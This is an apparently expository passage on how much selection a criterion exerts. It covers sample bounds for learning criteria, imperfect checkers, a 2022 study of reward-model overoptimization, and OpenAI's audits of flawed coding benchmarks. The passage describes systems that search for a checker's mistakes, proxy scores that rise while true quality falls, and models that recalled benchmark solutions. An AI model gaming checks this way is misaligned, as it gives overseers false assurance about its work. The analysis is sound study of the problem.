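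The device in the story acts only on the condition. A firefighter who heard "get my mother out" would know without asking that she should be alive. How much the overseer has to say depends on what the listener already knows, as with Ashby's designer on the telephone, and here also on whether the listener cares.

*Requisite Variety* discusses the same uncertainty for a finite message telling an AI system what people want. The message might be short if the system's concepts are close to ours, but otherwise it might need to be about as long as a description of a human brain that is detailed enough for a computer to run. The post suggests that in the second case the system might end up simulating people to consult them. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, so nobody can yet say how many bits it would take to choose a safe wish.

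### Learning a criterion from examples

An overseer who can't write down a criterion may still recognise a good answer. She could label some examples as acceptable or unacceptable and have a program pick, from a list of M criteria, one that agrees with all her labels. A standard result in learning theory gives a sufficient number of examples.

The result assumes that one of the M criteria matches her judgment of every outcome, that the list was fixed before she saw the examples, and that she labels every example correctly. It also assumes that the examples are drawn independently at random from the whole outcome set, with the same weights we use to measure mistakes.

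Consider a bad criterion that disagrees with her about more than a fraction ε of outcomes. The chance that it agrees with her label on one random example is less than 1 − ε. The chance that it agrees on all *m* examples is less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most M bad criteria, so the chance that even one of them survives is at most M × e^(−εm). To keep this below δ, it is enough to have

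*m* ≥ (1/ε)(ln M + ln(1/δ)).

Here ε is a share of all outcomes, but the overseer will only use the ones that pass. If the criterion she ends up with exerts *s* bits of selection, it accepts a fraction 2⁻ˢ of outcomes. Wrongly accepted outcomes could make up as much as ε of the total, so their share of the accepted ones could be as high as ε × 2ˢ. To keep that share to α or less, she needs

ε = α × 2⁻ˢ,

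and the number of examples becomes

*m* ≥ (2ˢ/α)(ln M + ln(1/δ)).

Suppose she wants at most a tenth of accepted outcomes to be wrong, with 99% confidence, so α is 0.1 and δ is 0.01. The table shows how many examples are enough for different lists and amounts of selection.

| Bits needed to choose from the list (log₂ M) | 1 bit of selection | 10 bits of selection | 20 bits of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
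| 10 | 231 | 118,000 | 121 million |
| 20 | 370 | 189,000 | 194 million |
| 40 | 647 | 331,000 | 339 million |

Both counts appear in the formula, but the number of examples needed grows much faster with bits of selection than with bits of choice. Each additional bit of selection doubles the number of examples, while adding 20 bits of choice, by going from a list of 2²⁰ criteria to one of 2⁴⁰, raises it by 75%.

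Acceptable outcomes become rarer as a criterion becomes more selective. If it accepts half of the outcomes, 370 random examples contain about 185 acceptable ones. If it accepts one in 1,024, getting 185 takes about 189,000 examples, and the person checking spends nearly all her time rejecting them.

These numbers are enough, but she may need fewer examples. Suppose the list contains 2²⁰ criteria of the form "below this temperature", each with a different limit. If she can choose which temperatures to label, she can find the right limit with 20 examples, each of which halves the number of remaining criteria.

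She can also save labels by drawing examples from a narrower set. To test a criterion the program has proposed, she can have a computer draw random outcomes and show her only those the criterion accepts. If more than a tenth of these were bad, the chance of seeing 44 good ones in a row would be less than 1%. So 44 labels are enough to test the criterion, however many bits of selection it exerts. With 10 bits, the computer has to go through about 45,000 outcomes to find 44 that the criterion accepts, but she labels only those 44. If one of them is bad, she can add it to her examples, have the program pick another criterion, and test that one on new draws.

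The program could also learn only from outcomes that she already knows are good, such as past work she was happy with. These examples can't show that a criterion is too broad, since even "accept everything" agrees with them all, so the program has to choose the narrowest criterion that fits. This works for the supervisor whose cards each name an unbroken range of temperature bands. If her good examples run from band 12 to band 15, the narrowest range that fits is 12 to 15. Provided the right criterion is also an unbroken range, the chosen range can't include a band that she would reject, and its only mistakes are good bands that it leaves out. With 528 possible ranges, 109 good examples are enough to be 99% sure that the chosen range leaves out no more than a tenth of the good outcomes.

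All these guarantees apply to outcomes drawn at random. An answerer that searches for whatever passes could submit only outcomes that the criterion wrongly accepts. If one in ten of the outcomes that a learned criterion accepts is wrong, and the wrong ones are the easiest to produce, every answer the overseer receives might be wrong. She can guard against this by labelling some of the answers the system submits, but she may need to label new ones whenever the system changes.

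### Searching with an imperfect checker

A checker that makes few mistakes can still be unreliable when right answers are rare. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, and an answerer submits answers until one passes.

| Share of submitted answers that are right | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1% |
| One in 1,024 | 91% |
| One in 1,048,576 | 99.99% |

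In the third row, an answer passes after about 91 attempts on average, whereas a perfect checker would need 1,024. An answer passes the imperfect checker sooner mostly because the checker accepts wrong answers. To reduce wrong answers to a tenth of those it accepts, it would have to accept only about one wrong answer in 9,200. As with the examples, and for the same reason, the required accuracy rises with the selection bits.

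The first row is encouraging because, if a more capable system is more often right, even a mediocre checker produces reliable results. But this assumes that the system doesn't look for the checker's mistakes. A system that did could have its answers accepted at a high rate even if few of them were right.

In an early experiment, "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as selection by an imperfect judge increases. In place of human judges, the researchers used a fixed reward model, which is an AI model that scores answers by how much people would like them. They trained a second, "proxy" reward model on the first one's preferences. They then had a language model produce *n* answers to a question, kept the answer that the proxy scored highest, and scored that answer with the first reward model.

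As *n* grew, the proxy's score for the chosen answer kept rising. The first model's score rose more slowly, and could eventually fall. The researchers fitted this score with the formula

*d*(α − β*d*),

where α and β are constants unrelated to the α above, and *d* is the square root of a measure of how far the choice of the best answer shifts the distribution of answers. The score is highest when *d* is α/(2β), and beyond that further selection makes it worse. Larger proxies held up better.

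This experiment varies the amount of selection but uses the same proxy as the criterion throughout, so the researchers make no further choice among criteria. Keeping the best of 1,024 answers exerts about 10 bits of selection, and going from 1,024 answers to 2,048 adds about one more. The study is old for the field, and its judge was another model instead of people, which let the researchers collect far more judgements. It shows that more selection by a flawed criterion can make the result worse, but the point at which this happens depends on the proxy and can't be carried over to other systems.

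### Audits of coding tests

Tests for computer programs are criteria that checkers apply automatically, and two audits by the AI company OpenAI give some idea of how often such criteria are wrong. Both audits covered benchmarks, which are sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. In each task, a system receives a description of a problem in real software and has to change the code so that it passes all of the tests, which the system doesn't see.

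The first benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 tasks. Three expert software engineers had independently reviewed each one to remove tasks that were unclear or had unfair tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of them, which its model o3 hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138, and another team verified any problem they found.

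They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task asked for a program to read type hints, which are notes in code about what kind of data it handles. The tests failed any solution without a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had repaired three. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

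These tests exerted too much selection, or at least the wrong kind, because they could reject a solution that did everything the description asked for. The auditors picked tasks that a model often failed, so they were likely to find tests that reject good solutions. The 59.4% is therefore not an estimate for the whole benchmark, although the 82 faulty tasks alone make up 16.4% of it. The audit also provides little evidence about how often tests accept bad solutions.

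OpenAI also found that the models had seen some of the tasks and their solutions in training, a problem separate from which answers the tests accept. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. Three models from different companies could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the description for some tasks.

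Training a model on the solutions puts more weight on outputs that pass the tests, so the same tests exert less selection on its output, as with the child who learned trigonometry. Someone who sees only the scores will conclude that the model has become better at programming.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. Over eight months, the best systems' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 possibly faulty tasks. AI agents then investigated these tasks and a researcher made the final judgement, while five software engineers independently reviewed each one. The agents and the researcher found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, and the engineers found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks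 were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

This audit also counted tests that let incomplete solutions through, which is the same fault as in the specification "is in order". The agents and the researcher found it in 4.1% of the tasks, while the engineers named it as the most common fault in 9.4%. Both figures may be too low, because the first filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a test that wrongly passes a solution leaves no failure to investigate. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks in the same depth.

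Neither audit varied the number of criteria to choose from or the amount of selection. Each compared what a fixed set of tests accepted with what somebody wanted. OpenAI notes that programmers had written the tests to confirm one particular change to the code, not to define what any good solution must do. Someone who turns such tests into a benchmark can adopt a long and detailed criterion with a single yes-or-no decision, but it took repeated expert reviews to find out what the criterion contained.

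The AI agents were useful in these reviews because they could run tests, read the surrounding code and look at how earlier attempts had failed. OpenAI says that models now make such faults easier to find. But the engineers judged more of the tasks to be broken than the agents did, and the two groups disagreed most about the tests that accept incomplete work.
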